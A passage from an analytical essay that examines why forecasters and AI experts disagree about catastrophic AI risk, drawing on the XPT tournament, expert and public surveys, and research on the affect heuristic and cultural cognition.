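But the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war are partly linked. Suppose two people both think an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of happening if AI can design pathogens and a 2% chance if it can't. If one is 90% sure that such AI is coming, that person should put the risk of a pandemic at 9.2%. If the other is only 10% sure, they should put it at 2.8%. One forecast is about three times the other because they disagree about AI, even though they agree completely about biology. AI could also make nuclear war more likely,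 for example by speeding up military decisions.

If causal links explained most of the correlation, we would expect it to fade for dangers that have little to do with AI. In the XPT, biosecurity specialists' median odds of a deadly pandemic were 2.4 times the superforecasters' for a natural pathogen and 2.7 times for an engineered one. The gap is almost as large for natural pathogens, even though AI can't have much to do with them. This gives some support to a general disposition, but not to an attitude toward technology in particular, because a natural pathogen isn't a technology. Someone who distrusts technology might also expect vaccines to fail, but that effect is less obvious. The comparison is rough because it involves only 14 specialists, and a difference between groups need not match the pattern among individuals.

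The correlation could also come from information that only some people have. People who have read a book about many different dangers, for example, may give higher answers on all of them than people who haven't. Information that everyone has can't produce the correlation, because it raises or lowers everybody's answers together. *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, includes a table of his personal forecasts for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other risks. Ezra Karger told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that many people cite this table. Readers who adopted its forecasts would seem to share a worldview even if they had only used the same source.

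Community is harder to separate from information, because people learn much of what they know from their colleagues and friends. Karger said that experts in the same field had very correlated beliefs compared with experts in other fields. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants expected to learn a lot if their own group changed its mind. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was most likely because people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though they could not rule out simple deference. Either way, friends could raise or lower one another's forecasts on every subject they discuss.

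The most obvious division in the XPT, between experts and superforecasters, can't explain a high correlation by itself. The experts' median odds were about eight times higher for AI extinction and about seven and a half times higher for nuclear extinction. If the two groups were the same size, answers within each group had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and answers on AI and nuclear war were unrelated within each group, pooling the groups would give a correlation of only about 0.17. Superforecasters' actual answers were more spread out than that, which would make the correlation even smaller. If the XPT correlations really are high, people within the same group must also differ consistently from one another. Those differences could still come from smaller communities within the groups. One way to test this would be to calculate the correlations separately for experts who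 attend effective altruism meetups and experts who don't.

### Habits with very small numbers

Two people can also hold the same opinion and write down different numbers. One might express "possible, but extremely unlikely" as 1% and the other as 0.0001%. If they do this on every question, one person's answers will all be 10,000 times the other's, and a factor analysis will find a strong common factor unrelated to beliefs about the world.

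The XPT's public survey shows that opinions and numbers can be only loosely connected. The researchers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, they asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance", after showing them examples such as the lifetime risk of dying from lightning, given as 1 in 300,000.

| Median public forecast for 2100 | In percent | As 1 in X | Change in log-odds |
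|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | −13.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | −13.3 |

Both forecasts fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. That is a change of about 13 in log-odds, more than six times the 2.1 gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on AI extinction. The change was almost the same for both questions, as we would expect if the new format affected how people used numbers in general and not what they thought about AI. But the follow-up introduced examples along with the new format, and the examples may have mattered more, since most people rarely think about chances as small as one in a million and a list of them suggests that such answers are normal.

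This experiment compares formats rather than people, and its subjects were members of the public, so it doesn't directly show that the XPT's forecasters had different habits. But some XPT results look like what such habits would produce. The institute reported that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. A commenter on its announcement gave the median forecasts of nuclear extinction as 0.55% for experts and 0.074% for superforecasters. Those forecasts differ by less than half a percentage point, but their odds differ by a factor of 7.5, almost as much as the factor of 8.1 for AI extinction.

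The ratio also tends to be larger for rarer events. It was 2.5 for catastrophe from any cause but 6.3 for extinction, which both groups thought less likely. Different habits with small numbers could explain this, because people vary more in the number they use for "very unlikely" than for "quite likely". So could a real disagreement about whether disasters tend to leave survivors.

Habits in using small probabilities can't easily explain the disagreement about AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' median was 2.13%, not far below their 3.62% for natural pathogens, but the ratio between the groups was 6.3 instead of 2.4. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be specifically about AI. The 2023 study also suggests this. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which suggests that the two camps used the scale somewhat differently, but they also disagreed about dates. The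 concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, a gap that habits with small probabilities can't explain.

Researchers could measure these habits by also asking forecasters about rare events with known frequencies. If people who overestimate deaths from lightning also give high forecasts for AI, pathogens and nuclear war, some of the common factor is just how people use numbers. Subtracting each person's error on the known events would give a better estimate of the rest of the factor.

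### Where one factor is not enough

A disposition that raised all of a person's answers equally would be easy to notice in short-run forecasts. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster differ by a factor of 8 in odds on AI extinction. If they differed that much on every question, then when one gave 10% to some ordinary event in the next two years, the other would give 47%.

The XPT report found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the forecasters most and least concerned about AI risk. Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest proponents of AI risk were extreme about the distant future but not about the near future. However, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most questions, with the largest gap on AI, and that AI specialists expected AI to reach various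 milestones somewhat sooner. Still, the gap on near-term questions was much smaller than a uniform disposition would produce.

This is good evidence against the idea that the worried forecasters expect the worst about everything. It also counts against the idea that the skeptics think nothing ever happens. If either group had a generally distorted view of the world, we might expect it to have done worse on the questions that have since resolved, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

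The agreement also makes it less likely that the main difference is about how fast AI is improving now. Someone who thinks recent progress is mostly hype and someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years should make different forecasts about the next two years. The groups in the 2023 study also expect similar AI capabilities by the end of the century, but disagree about what will happen to people as a result. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

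Several worldviews remain possible explanations because they make little difference to near-term forecasts. A person who trusts long theoretical arguments may rely on them heavily when predicting something that has never happened, but has little use for them when predicting next year's value of an annual statistic, since the recent trend is a better guide. A belief that civilization is fragile matters only when something puts civilization under strain. Someone may also expect the world to change slowly for now and extremely fast after some threshold, which a two-year forecast would not reveal. A dislike of technology also remains a possible explanation if it concerns what machines will eventually do to people rather than how quickly they will improve. In the model, all of these worldviews would have large loadings on questions about distant catastrophes and small loadings on short-run indicators.

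The contrast between near and distant questions could also come from forecasters' habits with numbers, which have little effect on a forecast of 40% but a large effect on a forecast of one in a million. We therefore can't tell from the contrast whether the common factor is a belief about the world or a way of writing down small probabilities.

One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the underlying trait might be neuroticism, the tendency toward anxiety and worry. The commenter described it as close to "a strong global prior that the world is/isn't dangerous" and thought it might explain how people could agree on 45 indicators and still disagree about extinction. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the XPT does not test it. For it to hold, general anxiety would have to affect people's long-run forecasts but not their short-run ones, perhaps because there is less evidence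 to constrain long-run forecasts.

Even among distant dangers, people who worry more about one do not always worry more about the others. Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over roughly the next century at about 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. The XPT's domain experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% from AI and 0.55% from nuclear war. Ord is therefore more worried than the typical expert about AI but less worried about nuclear war, even though existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Ord and the median superforecaster nearly agree about nuclear war but differ by a factor of about 29 in odds on AI. The one-factor model can assign such cases to the remainder, but the factor explains less as they become more common.

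### Two clusters of AI experts

The XPT correlations concern different dangers, whereas Field looked at how beliefs about AI relate to each other. Most of Field's respondents had not volunteered for anything to do with existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, around two thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. About 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

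Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed, and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
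| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The first three statements belong to the "controllable tool" cluster, and people who agreed with them were also more likely to want AGI soon. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field describes the two clusters as distinct worldviews.

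That description may be too strong. Field's diagram of the clusters includes every correlation of at least 0.25, and two answers with a correlation of 0.25 share only about 6% of their variance. Many respondents also belonged partly to both camps. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it, but the overlap looks more like a range of opinion than two separate camps.

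The statement about AI welfare hardly correlated with the others. If a single attitude toward AI determined all of these answers, people who saw AI as a mere tool should also have dismissed the idea that it could have welfare. The beliefs that did correlate are mostly reasons for one another, so ordinary reasoning could explain the correlations even if temperament played no part.

### Is familiarity evidence or selection?

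Field attributes the clusters to many experts not knowing the arguments. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

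The survey shows that safety concepts are not common knowledge among AI experts, but its abstract gets one figure wrong. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% knew the concept fairly well or well, and another 16% knew a little about it.

A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in that belief. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. The safety researchers may also have produced most of the correlation. Their average rating of the "overstated" statement was about 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is plausible for people who study it, they would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone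 else. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple check.

Familiarity among safety researchers is partly a result of selection, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for a safety fellowship. On a smaller scale, some academics may also have read about alignment in their spare time because they were already uneasy about AI. The survey responses could reflect selection too, since nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those interested in safety had more reason to respond.

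Some of the relationship could still reflect evidence. The term "instrumental convergence" covers an argument that an AI can't achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, if it is switched off. Someone who had never considered this might reasonably become more worried on hearing it. But people can also reach the conclusion without knowing the term. While 37% of respondents knew even a little about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so not knowing the term can't be the only reason the others aren't worried.

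Field's reading experiment was the most direct test of whether exposure changes minds. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading one of the three warnings or the magazine article, but the differences between the passages were too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that this resistance supports the idea of robust worldviews, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage. With groups that small, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between two passages only if their effects differed by at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading. The experiment makes it unlikely that a short passage transforms experts' opinions, but a course or several months of reading might have a considerable effect.

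A better study would randomly offer some machine-learning researchers a course on safety research and others a course of the same length on the strongest objections to it. It would ask for their forecasts before the course, immediately after it and a year later. If both courses moved people in the direction of the material, familiarity would be partly a cause of their beliefs, and the size of the change would show how much of the original correlation came from selection. Without the course on objections, the study could show only that people respond to whichever arguments they hear.

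## Whether liking or distrusting technology predicts forecasts

Correlations among forecasts can show that people differ in something general, but not what it is. A more direct approach is to measure one possibility, how much people like or distrust technology, and see whether it predicts their forecasts. This attitude is separate from how fast they expect change or how far they trust theory. Two psychological theories from research on older technologies explain how it could affect judgments of risk.

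### From a feeling to a risk rating

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it makes them feel. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used it to explain why people rating a list of hazards tend to call the more beneficial ones less risky. Among the things people actually use, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because societies ban or abandon whatever is both dangerous and useless. A single feeling behind both ratings would produce the opposite pattern. For example, people who like nuclear power would rate it both safer and more useful than people who dislike it would.

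Another explanation is that people weigh the benefits against the risks and report the net result, whether they are asked to rate risk or benefit. Finucane and colleagues tried to rule this out by hurrying people, since consulting a feeling takes less time than analysis. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risk and benefit to Australian society of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds per rating, with an on-screen countdown, and the rest had no time limit. Risk and benefit ratings were more negatively correlated in the hurried group, as the theory predicts.

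The correlation between perceived risk and benefit is stronger across items than across people. If we average the students' ratings of each item and then compare the items, the correlation is −0.80 for the hurried group and −0.75 for the unhurried one. We can also take each item, such as cars, and check whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. That correlation averages −0.37 over the 23 items for the hurried group and −0.12 for the unhurried one. For the unhurried students, risk and benefit therefore share 56% of their variance across items but about 1% across people.

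Only the correlation across people is evidence about dispositions. If students all agreed that cigarettes are dangerous and useless and that solar power is safe and useful, their answers would produce a strong correlation across items even if no student liked technology more than the others did.

The weaker correlation in the unhurried group is little evidence that feelings matter less to forecasters who deliberate over a four-month tournament. The unhurried students spent only about 5.5 seconds on each rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for the hurried ones.

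In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information meant to make a technology seem more or less attractive, and this changed how people judged both its risks and its benefits. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that replicated the main result with three technologies. People who learned that a technology was riskier judged it less beneficial, and people who learned that it was more beneficial judged it less risky. These experiments are better evidence than the correlations because the researchers controlled what people read.

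### Values and nanotechnology

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues trace attitudes toward technology to people's values about how society should work. According to their theory of cultural cognition, people fit their beliefs about risks to those values. Someone who admires free enterprise, for example, would be slower to believe that an industry is poisoning people than someone who already blames industry for inequality and pollution.

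They tested the theory on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports that few people in opinion polls knew much about nanotechnology, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators inferred that the public would warm to nanotechnology as people learned more about it. If they were right, giving people information should have made them more favorable on average.

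The experiment had 1,850 subjects, according to a summary of the same title by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group. Some received no information about nanotechnology, and others read a balanced account of its risks and benefits. The information divided people instead of winning them over. Compared with subjects who had read nothing, people with individualistic and hierarchical values thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and people with egalitarian and communitarian values thought the risks outweighed the benefits, according to a research brief by Pew Charitable Trusts (2009).

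The people who already knew about nanotechnology were disproportionately those whose values inclined them to favor it. In a press release, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that people enthused by technology "tend to learn about new technologies before other people do". Favorable attitudes were therefore a cause of familiarity, not an effect of it as the polls had suggested. Field's survey found that AI experts who knew safety concepts were more worried, and it would be a similar mistake to assume that the knowledge caused the worry.

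The hypothetical forecasters Ann and Ben moved in the same direction because they agreed on a likelihood ratio of 5. The nanotechnology readers moved in opposite directions, so they must have disagreed about what the information meant. Suppose the text contains one alarming argument and one reassuring one. A reader who distrusts industry might give the alarming argument a likelihood ratio of 3 and the reassuring one 2/3, which doubles their odds that the technology is dangerous. A reader who trusts industry might give the same arguments ratios of 1.5 and 1/3, which halves their odds. If both readers started with the same odds, their odds now differ by a factor of four.

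This can be rational. A person who knows of several companies that hid the dangers of their products has a reason to discount reassurance from the next one. The subjects were also judging whether benefits outweigh risks, which should depend partly on values. Two people can agree that a new material has a 2% chance of causing lung disease and still disagree about whether it is worth using. The experiment therefore shows that values affect how people respond to information about a technology, but not whether values affect the probabilities people would give.

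### Seventy-one statements about AI

Two German studies asked about probability separately. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 members of the public rated statements about what AI will do within ten years, such as "improves our health" and "destroys humanity". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements on how likely they were to come true, how risky they were for that person, how useful they were, and whether the outcome would be positive or negative. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the same 1,100 people with 119 academic AI experts, so the two papers' results for the public are not independent findings.

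The table shows the correlations from the comparison and their squares, which give the share of variance the two ratings have in common. "Value" is the positive-or-negative rating.

| Ratings compared | Experts | Shared variance | Public | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.295 | 8.7% | −0.639 | 40.8% |
| Risk and value | −0.418 | 17.5% | −0.749 | 56.1% |
| Risk and likelihood | 0.144 | 2.1% | 0.212 | 4.5% |
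| Benefit and likelihood | 0.401 | 16.1% | 0.143 | 2.0% |
| Value and likelihood | 0.393 | 15.4% | 0.039 | 0.2% |

These correlations are across people, not across the 71 topics as the original caption says. Their margins of error fit samples of 119 and 1,100, not 71. The 2024 paper also gives the same risk and benefit figure for the public and describes it as a difference between individuals. It reports the correlations across topics separately, as −0.524 for risk and benefit and 0.150 for risk and likelihood.

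As with the Australian students, the correlations across topics could come entirely from opinions that everyone shares, for example that AI misused by criminals would be dangerous and useless. The correlations across people compare each person's average ratings with other people's, so they can reveal a general attitude. This measure is imperfect because a person who happened to be shown many alarming statements would give higher risk and lower benefit ratings whatever their attitude.

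Among the public, people who rated AI as riskier also tended to rate it as less useful, as the affect heuristic predicts. The relationship was far weaker among the experts. Perhaps people who know a technology well judge its risks and benefits separately, while others rely on a general impression.

### How bad or how probable

The public's risk ratings share about nine times as much variance with its benefit ratings as with its likelihood ratings. This suggests that attitude may affect how bad an outcome seems far more than how probable it seems. If so, attitude would matter a great deal in arguments about whether to build AI, but rather little in a forecast of extinction by 2100.

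The 2024 study offers some support. It also used a short scale to measure technology readiness, a person's willingness and ability to take up new technology. People who scored higher rated AI as less risky (−0.152) and more useful (0.233), but their likelihood ratings were not significantly different. The correlation with usefulness, the stronger of the two, accounts for only 5.4% of the variance. When Brauner and colleagues also took into account age, gender and how well people felt they understood AI, technology readiness no longer predicted the risk ratings.

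But a strong effect of attitude on probabilities would also produce a low correlation with average likelihood, because the list mixes good outcomes with bad ones. Suppose an enthusiast rates every good outcome at +40 for likelihood and every bad one at −40, while a pessimist does the reverse. If each rates equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, both average zero, even though they disagree by 80 points about every statement. To detect such an effect, one would have to analyze the good and bad outcomes separately, but the averages in the table combine them.

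Experts who thought more highly of AI expected more of the statements to come true, and the two ratings shared about 15% of their variance. Many of the statements describe capabilities, such as driving cars or making medical diagnoses, so the correlation may arise because experts who expect AI to work well expect both more uses and more benefits. Wishful thinking could also produce this correlation.

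Some differences between the groups look like the pattern that averaging hides. The experts were more positive about AI overall and thought the worst outcomes much less likely. On a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen"), their average rating for AI destroying humanity within ten years was −76, while the public's was −20. For AI escaping human control, the averages were −24 and +18. However, the experts thought AI was more likely to destroy many jobs than the public did (57 against 46), so they did not play down every bad outcome. They also knew more about the technology, and comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of liking.

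The risk ratings are a poor measure of how bad an outcome would be. The public rated AI supervising people's private lives as riskier for them personally (67) than AI destroying humanity (42), and so did the experts (65 against 31). The destruction of humanity would be far worse, so people presumably gave it a lower risk rating because they thought it improbable. If so, the ratings mix badness with probability. Carelessness may also have played a part. The public rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less negative than the supervision of private life, even though they were told to assume the event had happened, and a typical respondent finished the whole survey in about ten minutes.

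### Dates for machine experience

One survey avoids some of these problems because it asked for actual forecasts. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for particular years, and others gave the years by which the probability would reach particular levels. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the median member of the public put it at 30% and 60%. Individual answers for 2100 had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points in both groups, a wide spread that personal traits might help explain.

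Dreksler and colleagues tested whether age, gender, religiosity, political orientation or frequency of AI use predicted the date at which a person thought the chance would reach 50%. Among the public, none had a detectable effect, including religiosity, which one might expect to influence views about whether a machine can have an inner life. Among researchers, only AI use predicted the date, and those who used AI more gave earlier dates. The median was 2088 for the 27 researchers who had tried generative AI once or twice and stopped, 2050 for weekly users, and 2043 for those who used it more than once a day.

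The effect is smaller than the extremes suggest. The median was 2050 among monthly users and 2048 among daily users, and the middle half of the heaviest users' answers ranged from 2030 to 2066. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of relationships tested. A few extremely late dates also distorted the averages, so Dreksler and colleagues advise against taking the size of the regression coefficient at face value. The null results are weak for the same reason, since a regression on dates can easily miss a trait that shifts the typical answer by a decade or two when some answers are hundreds of years in the future.

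The public's answers fit the idea that attitude affects evaluations more than probabilities. People who used AI more often were more inclined to want developers to build AI with subjective experience and less inclined to think it would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, but they did not expect it any earlier or later than others did. The researchers' answers do not fit this idea, because heavier users expected such systems sooner and were more supportive of building them, but their use of AI did not significantly predict how dangerous they thought the systems would be.

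AI use is also an ambiguous predictor. Someone may use AI daily because they like technology, which makes use a sign of attitude. But a daily user also sees more of what current systems can do, which is evidence. And a researcher who expects rapid progress has more reason to keep trying the latest models, so the forecast may come before the use. Dreksler and colleagues did not include a scale of attitudes toward technology, which might have helped distinguish these explanations.

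### Trust in science and worry about AI

Attitude predicts much more when a survey asks how people feel about AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible developments, including faked photos and audio meant to influence an election, robot caregivers and conscious robots. They also said whether they thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

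The survey's closest measure of a general attitude was a question about whether science lets us overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. On scales from 1 to 7, each additional point of trust in science was associated with 0.17 points less concern about AI and 0.22 points more agreement that its benefits outweigh its risks, after adjusting for AI use, gender, education and other characteristics. Predicted concern was therefore about one point lower for the most trusting answer than for the least trusting one. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were also less concerned, and women were more concerned than men.

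Two other predictors measured attitudes toward innovation and precaution. People who wanted Silicon Valley to have the freedom to innovate were less concerned about AI, and those who wanted scientists to understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications were more concerned. These results are less informative because both questions mention AI and may partly measure concern about AI itself.

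Palm and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in which "techno-skepticism" strongly predicted support for using AI. The scale included statements that do not mention AI, such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". These surveys make it fairly clear that people who distrust technology in general tend to be more wary of AI. But Palm and colleagues never asked how likely their eight developments were, and a person can be very concerned about something they think has only a 1% chance of happening.

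### From survey respondents to forecasters

The largest disagreements among forecasters concern probabilities that these rating scales cannot distinguish. On Brauner and colleagues' six-point scale, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at one in a billion would probably both choose "will not happen". The public's average rating for AI destroying humanity falls 40% of the way from "will not happen" to "will happen", but this cannot sensibly be read as a 40% chance of extinction within ten years.

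Still, suppose a correlation as large as the one in the German survey held between technology readiness and forecasts of AI extinction, at −0.152 with forecasts measured in log-odds. Suppose also that the forecasts had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A person one standard deviation below average in readiness would then give odds about twice as high as a person one standard deviation above. For this correlation to produce the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT, the average expert would have to be about six standard deviations less ready for technology than the average superforecaster, which is hard to imagine of people who specialize in AI.

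The true correlation among forecasters could be higher. Technology readiness is largely about being willing and able to use new devices, and a person may love gadgets but distrust the companies that make them. A scale closer to that distrust might predict forecasts better, and crude ratings tend to weaken any correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, the two people's forecasts would differ by a factor of about 6, a substantial part of many real disagreements. The correlation could also be lower, because people who volunteer for forecasting studies are probably more alike in their attitudes toward technology than the general public is. If nearly everyone on a panel likes technology, liking it cannot explain much of the difference between their forecasts.

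Even a strong correlation would not show that people's attitudes toward technology came before their forecasts, because worry about AI can also turn a person against technology. Experiments on the affect heuristic make this more plausible, since people who learned that a technology was risky also judged its benefits to be smaller. Personality traits such as openness are less likely to change with a person's opinion of AI, but openness correlated at only 0.136 with the German public's likelihood ratings, explaining under 2% of the variance.

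None of these surveys directly tested whether liking technology lowers a forecaster's estimate of AI risk, because none combined a general scale of attitudes toward technology with probabilities of catastrophe from practiced forecasters. Brauner and colleagues gave their technology readiness scale to the public but not to the experts, and Dreksler and colleagues collected probabilities without such a scale. The surveys' best evidence is indirect. Attitudes clearly predict how people feel about AI, but their relation to what people expect AI to do is weaker and less consistent, and the surveys measured that relation badly.

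## Starting assumptions about change, and whether they count as evidence

People may bring a liking or distrust of technology to a forecast before they look at any evidence about AI. They also differ in how fast they expect the world to change and how far they trust theory. Both differences came up constantly in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, including in arguments that had little to do with AI.

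### What each camp took for granted

Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. For the skeptics, it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. For the concerned group, it was the claim that humanity would keep surviving alongside machines smarter than people. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement is about more than AI.

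The skeptics cited examples of slow change. One pointed out that old technologies repeatedly stay in use longer than predicted, because forecasters underestimate how useful and familiar they are. Another argued that any new technology in wide use by 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023. The concerned group thought such precedents would no longer be a guide once AI was much more capable than people. One member of that group expected an advanced AI's aims to shape the planet, much as humans now shape it more than other mammals do.

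Skeptics tend to multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe, while the concerned group tends to multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. Each habit also depends on a starting assumption about which outcome is the default. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant with the alias Teshi called the first habit "default-success" reasoning and the second "default-failure" reasoning. If four things must go wrong and each has a probability of 30%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8%. If three things must go right and each has a probability of 70%, the chance of survival is 34% and the chance of catastrophe is 66%. Neither set of inputs looks extreme, but the two answers can't both be right, and most of the difference comes from the choice of default. The first calculation leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and the second leaves out ways to survive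 when something does go wrong, including luck.

### Beyond optimism and pessimism

The two groups' other forecasts don't fit a simple division between skeptics who think well of technology and concerned participants who fear it. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the median skeptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). Rosenberg and colleagues also asked them to divide their probability among a list of outcomes, which used a well-being scale from 0 to 10. The median country scored about 5.7 on that scale in 2020–2022.

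| Outcome by 2100 (median forecasts) | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4 because people misuse it | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
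| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The concerned group gave far more probability to extinction than the skeptics did, but also nearly three times as much to a world where life is much better than it is now. The skeptics gave more to a world much like the present one, and to a world where people have powerful AI but mostly don't use it. They were also slightly more worried about misery caused by human misuse, such as a global surveillance state. The skeptics varied a good deal on the much better world, and roughly a quarter of them gave it at least as much probability as the median concerned participant did. Still, if the concerned group simply distrusted technology, it would be unlikely to give a 38% chance to technology making life that much better.

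The two camps gave similar forecasts of severe harm over a thousand years (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics) but differed on when it might happen. The concerned group put 35% on the period before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the eight centuries after that. The skeptics put 7.6%, 12% and 20% on the same periods. (The skeptics' figures add up to almost 40% because medians of separate answers need not sum to the median of the total.) Their 20% for the last period comes to only about 2.4% per century, so even the skeptics expected the next two centuries to be the most dangerous. One concerned participant had guessed that, compared with the concerned group, the skeptics saw the risk as fairly constant over the next few centuries, which roughly fits the skeptics' medians up to 2200.

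The camps were much further apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future (2045 against 2450 for the skeptics), and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The skeptics expected machines to outthink people by 2100 but not to take over for another 350 years. They explained that many important tasks might keep needing humans for a long time, as happened with self-driving cars, and that physical skill would lag behind reasoning. They also thought AI might run short of useful training data, or that people might decide not to deploy it.

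Some of this gap may come from the wording. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers acting in their interests, or people who gradually become AIs. Several skeptics expected humans and AI to merge in a way the questions didn't capture.

A question about economic growth avoids this problem. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43%, with answers from 15% to 75%. The skeptics' median was 2%, and none went above 11.2%. The lack of overlap is striking because the researchers had recruited people for their views on catastrophe, not growth. The question also doesn't measure whether people think AI is good or bad. Ten participants said that such growth would make them more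 worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. In this small sample, the groups differed much more clearly in whether they expected fast change than in whether they expected good or bad change.

### The same divide outside the study

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of arguments about the effects of AI, made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They used language models to extract the arguments, break each one into premises, pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, and find where each pair conflicted. For existential risk, on average about 40% of the basic conflicts were over what causes what, 26% were over forecasts, 19% were over facts and 11% were over values.

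Koçak and colleagues describe the debate on existential risk as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee. The debate on jobs is about whether history is still a guide. Optimists argue that automation has always created new work, and pessimists reply that this will not happen again because machines can now do mental work too. The paper calls this continuity versus rupture, and an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* called it evolution versus revolution. This disagreement closely resembles the one in the adversarial collaboration about whether the world changes slowly.

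Two of the guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, had such a disagreement. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and Yampolskiy argued that existential risks allow no second chance. The language models classified this as a dispute about fact, but the two men could agree about every past technology and still disagree about whether AI is comparable.

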